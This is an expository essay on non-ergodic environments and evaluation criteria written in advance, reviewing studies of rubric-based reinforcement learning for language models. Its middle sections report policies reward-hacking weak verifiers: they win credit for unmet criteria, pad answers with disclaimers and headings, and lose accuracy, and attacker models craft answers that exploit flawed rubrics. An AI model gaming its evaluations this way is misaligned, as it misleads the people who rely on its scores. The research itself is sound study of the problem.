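# Non-ergodic environments and the limits of evaluation criteria written in advance

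## Ergodicity, rewards and rubrics

A random process is ergodic when one long run gives the same averages as many separate runs, and non-ergodic when those averages can differ. The idea goes back to nineteenth-century physics. Ludwig Boltzmann wanted to work out the long-run behaviour of a gas by averaging over all the states it could be in. This works only if a single gas, left alone for long enough, passes through those states in the right proportions. Economists, biologists and machine-learning researchers have since borrowed the word, though not always with the same meaning.

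In machine learning, ergodicity matters most for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Designers usually train such a system on many runs, which they can restart at will, and then deploy it in a world where it gets only one. They also have to define its rewards, normally before it starts. People disagree about whether anyone can do that adequately when some mistakes are permanent or when outcomes occur that nobody had listed, partly because they use "non-ergodic" to mean different things.

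### Agents, rewards and episodes

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the states that may follow. At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The return is the total of the rewards over a run, and textbooks give the agent the aim of maximising the expected return,

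$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$ and $T$ the length of the run. (Many versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor.)

Training is usually divided into episodes. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) have the agent act for a fixed number of steps in each episode, then return it to the same initial state. They score a learner by its regret, which is the sum over episodes of the gap between what the best policy would earn on average and what the learner's current policy earns on average. Because of the reset, only what the agent has learned carries over from one episode to the next. For example, a simulated robot that falls down the stairs starts the next episode back at the top.

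Fixing the policy removes the choices from the model and leaves a Markov chain, which is a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. Each move has a reward attached. Ergodicity is a property that this chain may or may not have.

### Two averages

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, write $r_t^{(i)}$ for the reward at step $t$ of run $i$. That leaves two ways to average. One can stop the clock at step $t$ and average over more and more runs, which gives the ensemble average:

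$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_t^{(i)} = \mathbb{E}[r_t].$$

Or one can stay with a single run $i$ and average over more and more steps, which gives the time average:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{(i)}.$$

The reward process is ergodic if the two agree with probability one.

Suppose a machine becomes either permanently good or permanently bad when it is switched on, with equal chances. A good machine gives a reward of 1 at every step, and a bad one gives 0. Across a very large number of these machines, half give a reward of 1, so the ensemble average is 0.5 at every step. The time average for a single machine is 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, so it never equals the ensemble average.

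The figure of 0.5 is correct as an average over many machines, so somebody who buys ten thousand can plan on it. A buyer of one machine can't, because that machine's average will not get any closer to 0.5 however long it runs. Training in episodes puts the learner in the bulk buyer's position if every reset redraws the machine's condition. The average over episodes then settles at 0.5 per step, and a standard algorithm will learn to switch the machine on rather than take a sure 0.4.

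Nothing about this machine changes once it is running, so the example separates non-ergodicity from non-stationarity, which people often confuse with it. In a non-stationary process, the probabilities shift over time. Li (2025), in *Poincaré Meets Bellman*, distinguishes the two and notes that a mixture with a persistent hidden component can be non-ergodic even though its probabilities never change. Here the hidden component is the machine's condition.

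### When the averages agree

Now make the condition temporary. At each step a good machine fails with probability 0.1 and a bad one recovers with probability 0.1. The ensemble average over a large fleet, half of it good at the start, is still 0.5. But now every single machine also averages 0.5 in the long run, because each one spends about half its time in each condition. (Strictly, this holds with probability one; a machine that never fails is possible and has probability zero.)

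Explaining what made the difference requires a few terms from Markov chain theory. A state is recurrent if the chain is certain to return to it, and transient if it may not. Recurrent states fall into classes. Within a class, the chain can get from any state to any other, and it never leaves the class. A chain is ergodic if every state is reachable from every other and the chain does not run in a fixed cycle. A unichain is slightly more general, with a single recurrent class and possibly some transient states that the chain eventually leaves for good.

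Baumann and colleagues prove that a finite unichain without a fixed cycle makes the two averages agree in the long run, and the reason is easy enough to put in words. Start many copies of the chain wherever you like. All of them end up in the same recurrent class, and the effect of the starting point fades at a geometric rate, so the share of copies in each state approaches one fixed set of proportions, the stationary distribution. With the repairable machine the fading is quick: if every machine starts good, 90 per cent are good after one step and about 55 per cent after ten. Next, follow one copy. It keeps coming back to every state in the class, and each time it comes back the future looks just as it did on the previous visit, so over a long stretch the fractions of time it spends in the various states approach those same proportions. Both averages therefore come to

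$$\rho = \sum_{s,s'} \mu(s)\,P(s,s')\,g(s,s'),$$

where $\mu$ is the stationary distribution, $P(s,s')$ the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $g$ the reward for the move. The permanent machine has two recurrent classes of one state each. Which class a run lands in decides everything after, and no common set of proportions exists for the runs to approach.

Baumann and colleagues give two definitions of ergodicity. The strict one requires the ensemble and time averages to match at every step from the start, while the asymptotic one requires them to match only eventually. A fleet of repairable machines that all start in the good state fails the strict test, because its ensemble average after one step is 0.9, but it passes the asymptotic one. Cyclic behaviour fails even the asymptotic test. If each machine strictly alternates between good and bad, its time average is 0.5,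 but the average across a fleet started in the same state alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Baumann and colleagues regard this as a minor restriction in practice, since a positive chance of staying in some state is usually enough to break the cycle.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If every reward is the same, both averages equal that reward for any chain.

Average-reward reinforcement learning maximises the long-run average directly, but this does not avoid the problem, because it still averages over runs after averaging over time. It calls the resulting quantity the gain. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) covers worlds that may have several recurrent classes, where the best achievable gain is constant within a class but can differ between classes. For the permanent machine, the gain is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. Before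 the switch goes on, the gain is 0.5 because it is an expected value.

### Three meanings of "non-ergodic"

So far "non-ergodic" has meant that the averages of the rewards differ. Researchers on safe exploration usually use the term to mean that the agent cannot always go back, regardless of rewards. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Their example of a non-ergodic world is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. A trap is a state from which the agent can never regain the performance it could have had.

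Even the definitions that concern states differ. Baumann and colleagues, following a standard textbook, call an MDP ergodic if every fixed deterministic policy produces a single recurrent class, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel require only that each state be reachable from every other under some policy. A world consisting of a two-position switch that the agent can flip at any time is ergodic by Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, since the agent can always flip it back, but not by the textbook definition, because the policy of never touching the switch makes each position a separate recurrent class. The weaker property is called "communicating" in recent theory, and there would be less confusion if everyone used that word.

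The two senses also differ on absorbing states, which an agent can enter and never leave. Baumann and colleagues list these among the things that break ergodicity, which is right on their strict definition. But suppose a machine fails for good with probability 0.01 at each step. Every run eventually ends in failure, so this chain has a single recurrent class, the failed state, and is asymptotically ergodic by their theorem. Both long-run averages go to zero. Looking only for a gap between them would not reveal the problem, which is a good reason to ask about irreversibility separately.

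A third usage comes from economics and biology. The economist North (1999), in *Dealing with a Non-Ergodic World*, contrasted risk, which one can insure against, with uncertainty, under which one may not even know what the possible outcomes are. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The theoretical biologist Kauffman (2022), in *Is There a Fourth Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work*, starts from a count of proteins. With 20 amino acids to choose from, there are about $10^{260}$ possible proteins 200 units long. If each of the universe's $10^{80}$ particles had produced a new one every $10^{-43}$ seconds for the universe's $10^{17}$ seconds, the total would be around $10^{140}$, a vanishing fraction. (Kauffman puts the time needed to make them all at the age of the universe raised to the 37th power. His inputs give roughly the eighth power, which is hopeless enough.)

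By that count, the space of proteins is far too large to visit, but we can write down the rule that generates every protein in it. Kauffman's other argument is the relevant one for criteria written in advance. He argues that nobody can list all the uses of an engine block or deduce the rest from those already known. It can serve as a paperweight, for example, and its corners can crack coconuts. Evolution, he argues, keeps producing such unlisted uses, and each one makes more possible, so the space of possibilities grows as the process runs. *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024) describes the same idea using Kauffman's term "the adjacent possible", the set of next steps open to a system at a given moment, which changes with every step the system takes.

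Succi (2022), in *The world beyond physics*, objects that whether Newtonian systems are ergodic is still an open question, which makes Kauffman's distinction between them and living things less clear. Kauffman also concludes that entropy falls in the biosphere and that the second law of thermodynamics fails there. That conclusion is much more contentious, but the argument about unlisted uses does not depend on it.

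Li points out that non-ergodicity is, strictly speaking, a property of a stationary process or of a model with an invariant distribution, so calling an adaptive agent "non-ergodic" has no literal meaning until someone specifies that model. If new kinds of state keep appearing, there may be no settled distribution, and the averages we would compare may not exist. The third sense is therefore better read as a claim about what anyone can list or learn than as a stronger form of the first.

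A state can also be new to the agent without being new to the environment. In the model of Zhu and colleagues, the set of states is finite and fixed, but the agent at first knows of only some of them. When it encounters an unknown state, it gives that state the average value of the known ones and continues learning. They prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that unknown states are, with high probability, worth no more than the average known state, and the agent returns to familiar states after every episode. The result does not extend to a world with infinitely many states.

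A world can have any one of the three properties without the other two. The rewards in the table are artificially simple so that each property appears by itself.

| World | Reward averages differ | Some states cannot be left or regained | New kinds of state keep appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine that turns out permanently good or bad | yes | yes | no |
| A two-way switch, set at random at the start, which the agent's policy never touches; "up" pays 1 and "down" pays 0 | yes | no | no |
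| A vase that can break and never mend, with a reward of 1 at every step regardless | no | yes | no |
| An endless corridor of rooms, each unlike the ones before, with doors that open both ways and a reward of 1 at every step | no | no | yes |

A less contrived case is the main example in Baumann and colleagues, a repeated coin toss whose wins and losses scale with the player's wealth. The average across many players differs from a single player's average over time, even though no single toss is ruinous.

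### Rubrics and verifiers

A reward function is the rule that turns what happened into the number the agent receives. For the machine, that rule takes one line. Nobody has such a line for tasks like answering a patient's question or drafting a contract, and one common substitute is a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual form. Each task has a list of written criteria, with positive weights for things the response should do and negative weights for things it should avoid. A language model acts as the verifier, judging whether each criterion holds, yes or no, and the reward is a weighted share of those judgements. A person or an ordinary program can also serve as verifier. *RubricHub* (2026) uses a program to check objective constraints such as format or word count, and a language model to judge qualities such as depth of reasoning or tone.

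A rubric for a reply to a customer might give three points for stating the correct refund date and one for a polite closing. Someone chose those criteria and their point values before seeing the reply. The verifier also scores the reply itself, usually before the customer has read it. A grounded reward is instead based on what the reply caused.

Judging whether a rubric is good already involves some guessing about the future. *Rubricon* (2026) recommends coverage, meaning the criteria catch the failures models exhibit, and headroom, meaning the score still separates better from worse responses as models improve. It also recommends using as few criteria as necessary and leaving out any that a simple verifier cannot grade reliably. This is sensible advice for keeping noise out of the reward, but it means a consideration can be left out of the rubric because it is hard to check, however much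 it matters.

### The claim about criteria written beforehand

In an open-ended setting, new kinds of situation or outcome keep arising. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give the term a narrower technical meaning, in which a system is open-ended for a given observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. It is novel if, whenever the observer stops learning, something harder to predict always comes later. It is learnable if seeing more of the past makes what comes later easier to predict. A television showing random static is learnable but soon stops being novel, while a television that somebody keeps switching to arbitrary new channels is novel but not learnable. The broader meaning also covers the second television, and an agent working in the world has no guarantee that its surprises will be learnable.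 Usage also varies between fields. According to *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024), reinforcement-learning researchers tend to mean a series of environments that do not differ dramatically from one another, while economists mean events with no statistical relation to earlier ones.

The claim examined here is that agents in non-ergodic or open-ended worlds cannot rely on criteria written beforehand. Few authors state it so directly. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, says that fixed reward functions limit agents' ability to adapt, and studies an alternative in simulation. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning largely overlooks robustness to a qualitatively unknown future. *Echo* (2026) describes a more practical version of the problem,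 in which an agent working in a digital workspace gathers plenty of experience but cannot automatically tell whether a change it made served the task's real purpose.

The claim's plausibility depends heavily on which sense of "non-ergodic" it uses. The good-or-bad machine has a complete and correct reward function that was written in advance. The problem there is the averaging, so a difference between averages is not in itself an objection to writing criteria early. Irreversible steps seem, if anything, to favour writing them early, because an agent that cannot survive a mistake cannot learn from it and needs to be warned beforehand. The claim looks strongest where new kinds of outcome keep appearing, since nobody can write a criterion that names an outcome nobody has thought of. Even there, a general criterion, such as a rule to ask before doing anything permanent, may cover cases its author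 never imagined, provided the agent can recognise them.

Reliance is also a matter of degree. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats an absolute prohibition as the extreme case of a prior belief, one that no later experience can change. This keeps experience from eroding the rule, but also from correcting it if it is wrong. On this account, whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad a violation would be and how confidently people can specify the right conduct in advance.

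## Rubrics written in advance and how they fail under training

Reinforcement learning works best for language models when a program can check the answer, as it can in much of mathematics and coding. Where no such check exists, the main alternative to a rubric is a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. As Gunjal, Wang and colleagues point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), reward models tend to base their scores too much on superficial features such as length and formatting, and training them requires large numbers of human comparisons.

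A rubric states its criteria explicitly, so a doctor who disagrees with a medical rubric can point to the line she would change, and a developer can see which criteria an answer lost points on. Experts also need to write a rubric only once, and a model can then apply it to any number of answers. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) gives this reuse as the reason rubrics now dominate the assessment of open-ended medical answers. Rubrics can also help with checkable tasks. A test of the final answer gives full reward to a correct answer reached by bad reasoning, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise the spurious steps.

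### HealthBench and the scoring rule

The standard example is HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, checks which ones an answer meets.

To check the grader, OpenAI compared it with 60,896 physician judgements on 34 criteria that recur across conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the comparison on 3,000 answers and got a macro-F1 of 0.707, close to the original 0.709. Macro-F1 scores the grader separately on "met" and "not met" and averages the two, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The grader's agreement with physicians is therefore reproducible but well short of perfect. Physicians' judgements are also an inconsistent standard. The statistical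 model in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) leaves 81.8 per cent of the variation in them unexplained.

To write the training reward as a formula, let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$ (negative for a fault) and $g_k$ the verifier's verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, uses the reward

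$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

The score is the total weight of the positive criteria met and the faults avoided, divided by the total of all weights. Suppose a rubric has positive criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and one fault with a weight of 4. An answer that meets the first two criteria and avoids the fault scores (5 + 3 + 4)/14 = 12/14, or about 0.86. If it commits the fault, it scores 8/14, or about 0.57. A blank page scores 4/14, or about 0.29, because it avoids the fault.

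HealthBench itself subtracts points for faults and divides only by the positive weights, so the same three answers score 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Absolute scores under the two rules are not comparable, but both rules put the answers to any one prompt in the same order. The order is what matters for GRPO, the training algorithm in the studies below, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

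A weighted sum also lets an answer offset a serious error with points earned elsewhere. One of the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues published concerns a patient with severe acidosis. The textbook formula gives 780 units of bicarbonate, but the safe course is to start with about 150. An answer that recommended all 780 at once would fail the dosing criterion but still earn at least 8 of the 23 available points for applying the formula and using the patient's data correctly. *ClinConsensus* instead gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of its criteria. This penalises thin answers, but an otherwise thorough answer that recommended a dangerous dose could still receive credit.

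### Turning rubrics into rewards

Gunjal and colleagues assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts and had OpenAI models write a rubric for each, based on a reference answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their best version scored up to 31 per cent higher in relative terms on HealthBench than a model trained on 1-to-10 ratings the judge gave without a rubric, and up to 7 per cent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In that version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of using the weighted sum, so the researchers did not have to tune the weights by hand.

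A further experiment used HealthBench prompts for training and held out 1,000 for testing. Models trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8 per cent. Those trained on model-written rubrics scored 35.9 per cent if the rubric writer had seen a reference answer and 32.0 per cent if it had not. Models trained on ratings alone scored 23.9 per cent. These results are good evidence that written criteria carry useful information, and that much of it comes from the expert answer on which they are based.

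Removing the negative criteria made no measurable difference to the score, which stayed at 37.2 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful negative criteria are hard to write because the writer must anticipate the model's most common or most serious failures. In their main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench answers, so the test could not show whether a model had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes. This objection does not apply to the multiple-choice gain.

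### When the verifier is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such exploitation using judges that played no part in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from the RubricHub collection. They ran each training twice, changing only the verifier, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak verifier and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model, as the strong one. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. On the model's answers from before this training, the weak verifier matched the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria, while the strong one matched it on 92 per cent in both domains.

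Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria the policy had just gained credit for and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Domain | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the weak medical run, roughly two-thirds of the newly credited weight was for things that none of the three panel judges could find in the answer. The true share of mistaken credit is probably higher, since the measure counts only unanimous rejections. The problem also occurred in larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the medical figure again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

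The panel consists of language models, so it could share the verifiers' blind spots. Its unanimous rejections reached a macro-F1 of about 0.80 when compared with human experts' judgments. HealthBench offers a partly independent check, because physicians wrote its criteria and a different model graded the answers. The score of the policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost a quarter of its gain, but their listed scores give 19 per cent. The policy trained with the strong verifier finished at 0.316.

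The researchers also had a model sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. Suppose a rubric for a refund letter asks for the refund date and the reason for the delay. A verifier might give credit for the date alone, treat an unstated reason as implied, or accept related material that doesn't meet the criterion, such as a general paragraph about refunds. These three types of error made up 36, 35 and 29 per cent of cases respectively. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in almost the same proportions.

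Running a panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to produce the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In every run the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak verifier, it stopped shrinking at around the time the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

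This exercise also showed that the untrained policy could already satisfy most of the rubric when told what was in it. The panel gave it 0.75 when its instructions included the medical rubrics, while the policy trained with the weak verifier never scored above 0.38 without them. This suggests that much of what the policy had to learn in training was what to include without being told.

### When the rubric leaves something out

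A rubric can fail even when the verifier makes no mistakes. In the worked example, an answer that meets all three positive criteria and avoids the listed fault scores 14/14, even if it also contains ten false statements that no criterion covers. A better verifier cannot fix this, because the rubric is incomplete.

To look for omissions in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy from the strong-verifier medical run with the same model before training. A panel of judges from three models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when using the rubric. Without it, judges from the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

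The likely reason is that the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for including things. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while those penalising errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. Training raised the share of the first group that answers satisfied from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share for the second fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The figure for safety disclaimers, which take one stock sentence, rose from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. A longer answer has more chances to include a listed fact, but also more chances to be wrong. These are correlations, and the study did not test whether retraining with a rebalanced rubric would restore quality.

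It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. This fits the finding by Gunjal and colleagues that negative criteria added nothing. Theorists have studied the same problem using formal models in which the reward leaves out attributes people care about.

The judges without the rubric still had criteria. They were instructed to rate completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and were told what the scores meant. They were also told to score a response that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. This puts long answers at a disadvantage, which may account for some of the 78.4 per cent. The study checked the panel against human experts on individual criteria, but not on these overall preferences.

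The comparison was between a detailed rubric for each prompt and a single short, general rubric for all prompts, both written in advance. The general rubric caught the padding and the errors. But when Gunjal and colleagues used a generic list as the training reward, it did worse than prompt-specific rubrics because it left out what each question required. General criteria may be more useful as a safeguard alongside specific ones than as a replacement.

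Overall quality fell less, by only 0.24, when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts. This smaller drop is more likely due to the different prompts than to HealthBench's rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues note that it is consistent with the rubrics' better balance, since 22.5 per cent of their weight goes to avoiding errors and unwanted content. But the policy had not trained on these rubrics, and the judges rating quality did not see them, so their balance cannot explain the smaller drop.

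### Hiding part of the rubric

A policy can easily exploit a criterion that earns the same reward at every step. Once it has learned to satisfy "well organised" with a bulleted summary, for example, it can use one in every answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the wording of the rubrics fixed but ignored a random part of each, typically 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria, at every training step. They scored all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise comparing the answers would be meaningless.

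Their explanation for why this might help comes from the variance of an answer's lead over its group. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, that variance is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2,$$

where $\delta_k$ is how far the answer's result on criterion $k$ exceeds the group's average. Suppose one answer leads by 6 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of six. With $f = 0.5$, both keep an average lead of 3. But the first answer's lead is always either 6 or 0, with a variance of 9, while the second's is usually between 2 and 4, with a variance of 1.5. Noisier rewards slow learning, so dropout should slow down tricks aimed at one criterion more than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have established it.

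They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the policy on benchmarks outside the training set. Without dropout, Sonnet's medical score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same model climbed to 72 per cent. In science, Sonnet's score dropped almost 22 points from its peak. By then every science answer reached the length limit, and the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

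Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science. The peak score hardly changed, and the gain came from a slower decline afterwards. Even with dropout, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. In the medical runs, dropping 60 per cent of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, presumably because too little of the rubric was left.

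Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because dropping each criterion independently half the time removes both members of a pair only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes both half the time, and this added another 0.8 to 2.8 points. Nearly all of these figures come from single training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Both judges graded against the same written criteria, so the gap between their scores measures verifier error and does not capture faults that no criterion covers.

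### Criteria that are themselves mistaken

Models now write many of the rubrics used in training, and a rubric can include wrong criteria as well as omit needed ones. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks in which a question calls for a conclusion that the supplied documents cannot support. Each task has a certificate listing what an honest answer must acknowledge and must not claim. A model writes a rubric without seeing the certificate, and an attacker model then writes an answer designed to score highly on that rubric. The rubric counts as exploited if a checking model, called the oracle, finds that this answer violates the certificate and the answer still scores at least as well as a prepared honest one.

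One task required a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents Covid-19. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and gave no such probability. The rubric, written by a Claude Sonnet model, awarded full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents supported no estimate, scored 36.

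Attackers exploited between 8 and 26 per cent of rubrics on the main set of 150 tasks, depending on which of eleven models wrote them, and between 36 and 98 per cent on 45 tasks selected for difficulty. They exploited none of the rubrics based on the certificates on those 45 tasks, which suggests that criteria written in advance can work when their author knows where the trap is. However, this was a favourable test, because the same certificates defined what counted as a violation. A crude rubric that asked for decisive, well-cited answers failed on 64 per cent of the hard tasks, and the rubrics from seven of the eleven models did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can guide an attacker.

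Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. On the hard tasks, Claude Opus 5's failure rate fell from 36 to 22 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5's from 67 to 49 per cent. Only Sonnet 5's drop was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

It is hard to know how much weight to put on the absolute rates, because they vary with the model used as the oracle. When the researchers kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the oracle, the exploitation rate was 33, 76 or 67 per cent.

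A flawed rubric may do little harm until something searches for its flaws, as reinforcement learning does. In a smaller test on 18 of the hard tasks, Qin and colleagues had a model that never saw the rubric write five answers to each task, then picked the highest-scoring one. In 13 tasks, at least one of the five answers was honest, and the highest-scoring answer was honest every time. In the other five tasks, none of the answers was honest. The researchers did not, however, train a model on these rubrics.

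### How far better verifiers and rubrics help

Defenders of rubrics can reply, with considerable support from the evidence, that these failures shrink as the tools improve. Switching to the strong verifier cut the loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, as rated by one panel model. Reference answers improved model-written rubrics. Yang and colleagues also cite work that adds criteria against known failures, though writing them takes effort. Training with the strong verifier also improved the policy on one measure, raising its HealthBench score by about half on physicians' criteria that it had never trained on.

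I think this reply is largely right about verifier error, where the main obstacle is the price of a good verifier. It is less convincing about omissions. The trained model came closest to parity in the science run with the strong verifier, but even there it won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons when the judges had no rubric. Better criteria might close the rest of the gap, but nobody in these studies trained a policy on a rebalanced rubric to test this. Other researchers revise the rubric during training, so it is no longer fixed in advance.

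None of these failures requires a non-ergodic environment. In each experiment, the policy wrote a single answer to a prompt from a fixed set and received a score. Each prompt was a separate episode, so an average over many prompts was a sensible measure. Nothing irreversible could happen either, since a policy that recommends 780 units of bicarbonate in training loses some points but no patient receives the dose.

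The experiments measure the harm from incomplete criteria when designers could have foreseen most of the failures. Padding, false claims and half-answered questions are familiar problems, and in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues the mix of verifier errors barely changed as training went on. The experiments therefore have only a weak link to the third sense of "non-ergodic", in which new kinds of outcome keep appearing, although a policy can find behaviour that the rubric's author did not expect.

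## Why an average over many runs can mislead an agent that runs once

A policy that maximises an average over many runs can ruin an agent that runs only once, even if the agent's reward is complete and accurate. The physicist Ole Peters first made this argument about economics. In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), he says that the leading theories of choice make "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". The economist Rao explains in *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* (2021) that Peters thinks people who judge a gamble by its expected value act as if they could transfer money between copies of themselves in parallel worlds. Peters's alternative, known as ergodicity economics, is to maximise the rate at which wealth grows over time.

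Baumann and colleagues apply the argument to reinforcement learning. They conclude that expected return is the wrong target when rewards are non-ergodic and designers care about how each agent performs once deployed. Rewards are non-ergodic here if their average over many runs differs from their average over time in a single long run.

### The coin toss

Peters's standard example is a repeated bet on a fair coin. An agent starts with 100 and stakes a fraction $F$ of its wealth each round. Heads adds 50 per cent of the stake, and tails takes away 40 per cent.

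If the agent stakes everything, each round multiplies its wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. These average 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round and reaches $100 \times 1.05^{100}$, or about 13,150, after 100 rounds.

A typical run has about as many heads as tails. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$ per round, a loss of about 5.1 per cent. After 50 heads and 50 tails, an agent that started with 100 has $100 \times 0.9^{50}$, or about 0.52.

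Both figures are correct. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, but three of the four are losses. With more rounds, the gains become concentrated in a smaller share of runs. After 100 rounds, more than half of the expected wealth comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which make up only about one in 62,000. The buyer of ten thousand good-or-bad machines could plan on the average, but someone who paid for ten thousand separate 100-round runs of the toss could not, because probably none of those runs would have that many heads.

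To find the best stake for a long run, take logarithms, which turn the product of the rounds' factors into a sum. By the law of large numbers, the average of that sum along a single run approaches its expected value, so the two averages agree for the logarithm of wealth even though they differ for wealth itself. The growth rate per round is

$$g(F) = \tfrac12\ln(1+0.5F) + \tfrac12\ln(1-0.4F) = \tfrac12\ln(1+0.1F-0.2F^2).$$

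The expression inside the last logarithm is largest when $0.1 - 0.4F = 0$, at a stake of a quarter. Wealth then grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.0125}$ a round, or about 0.62 per cent. Growth is zero when $0.1F = 0.2F^2$, at a stake of a half. Gamblers and investors call this way of choosing a stake the Kelly criterion, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly.

| Stake each round | Expected wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
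|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100 | 100 |
| a quarter | 346 | 186 |
| a half | 1,181 | 100 |
| everything | 13,150 | 0.52 |

### A standard algorithm learns a losing policy

Learning algorithms only estimate expected values from samples, so it was unclear whether one would make this mistake in practice. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, with its default settings. The agent chose its stake each round and received the change in its wealth as the reward. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each, starting each run with a wealth of 100. The median final wealth was 0.00025, and the mean was 115.

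The policy was less risky than staking everything, which would have left a median of about $10^{-21}$. A constant stake of about 69 per cent would produce the observed median. Baumann and colleagues think a few training episodes with enormous returns led PPO to overvalue risky policies.

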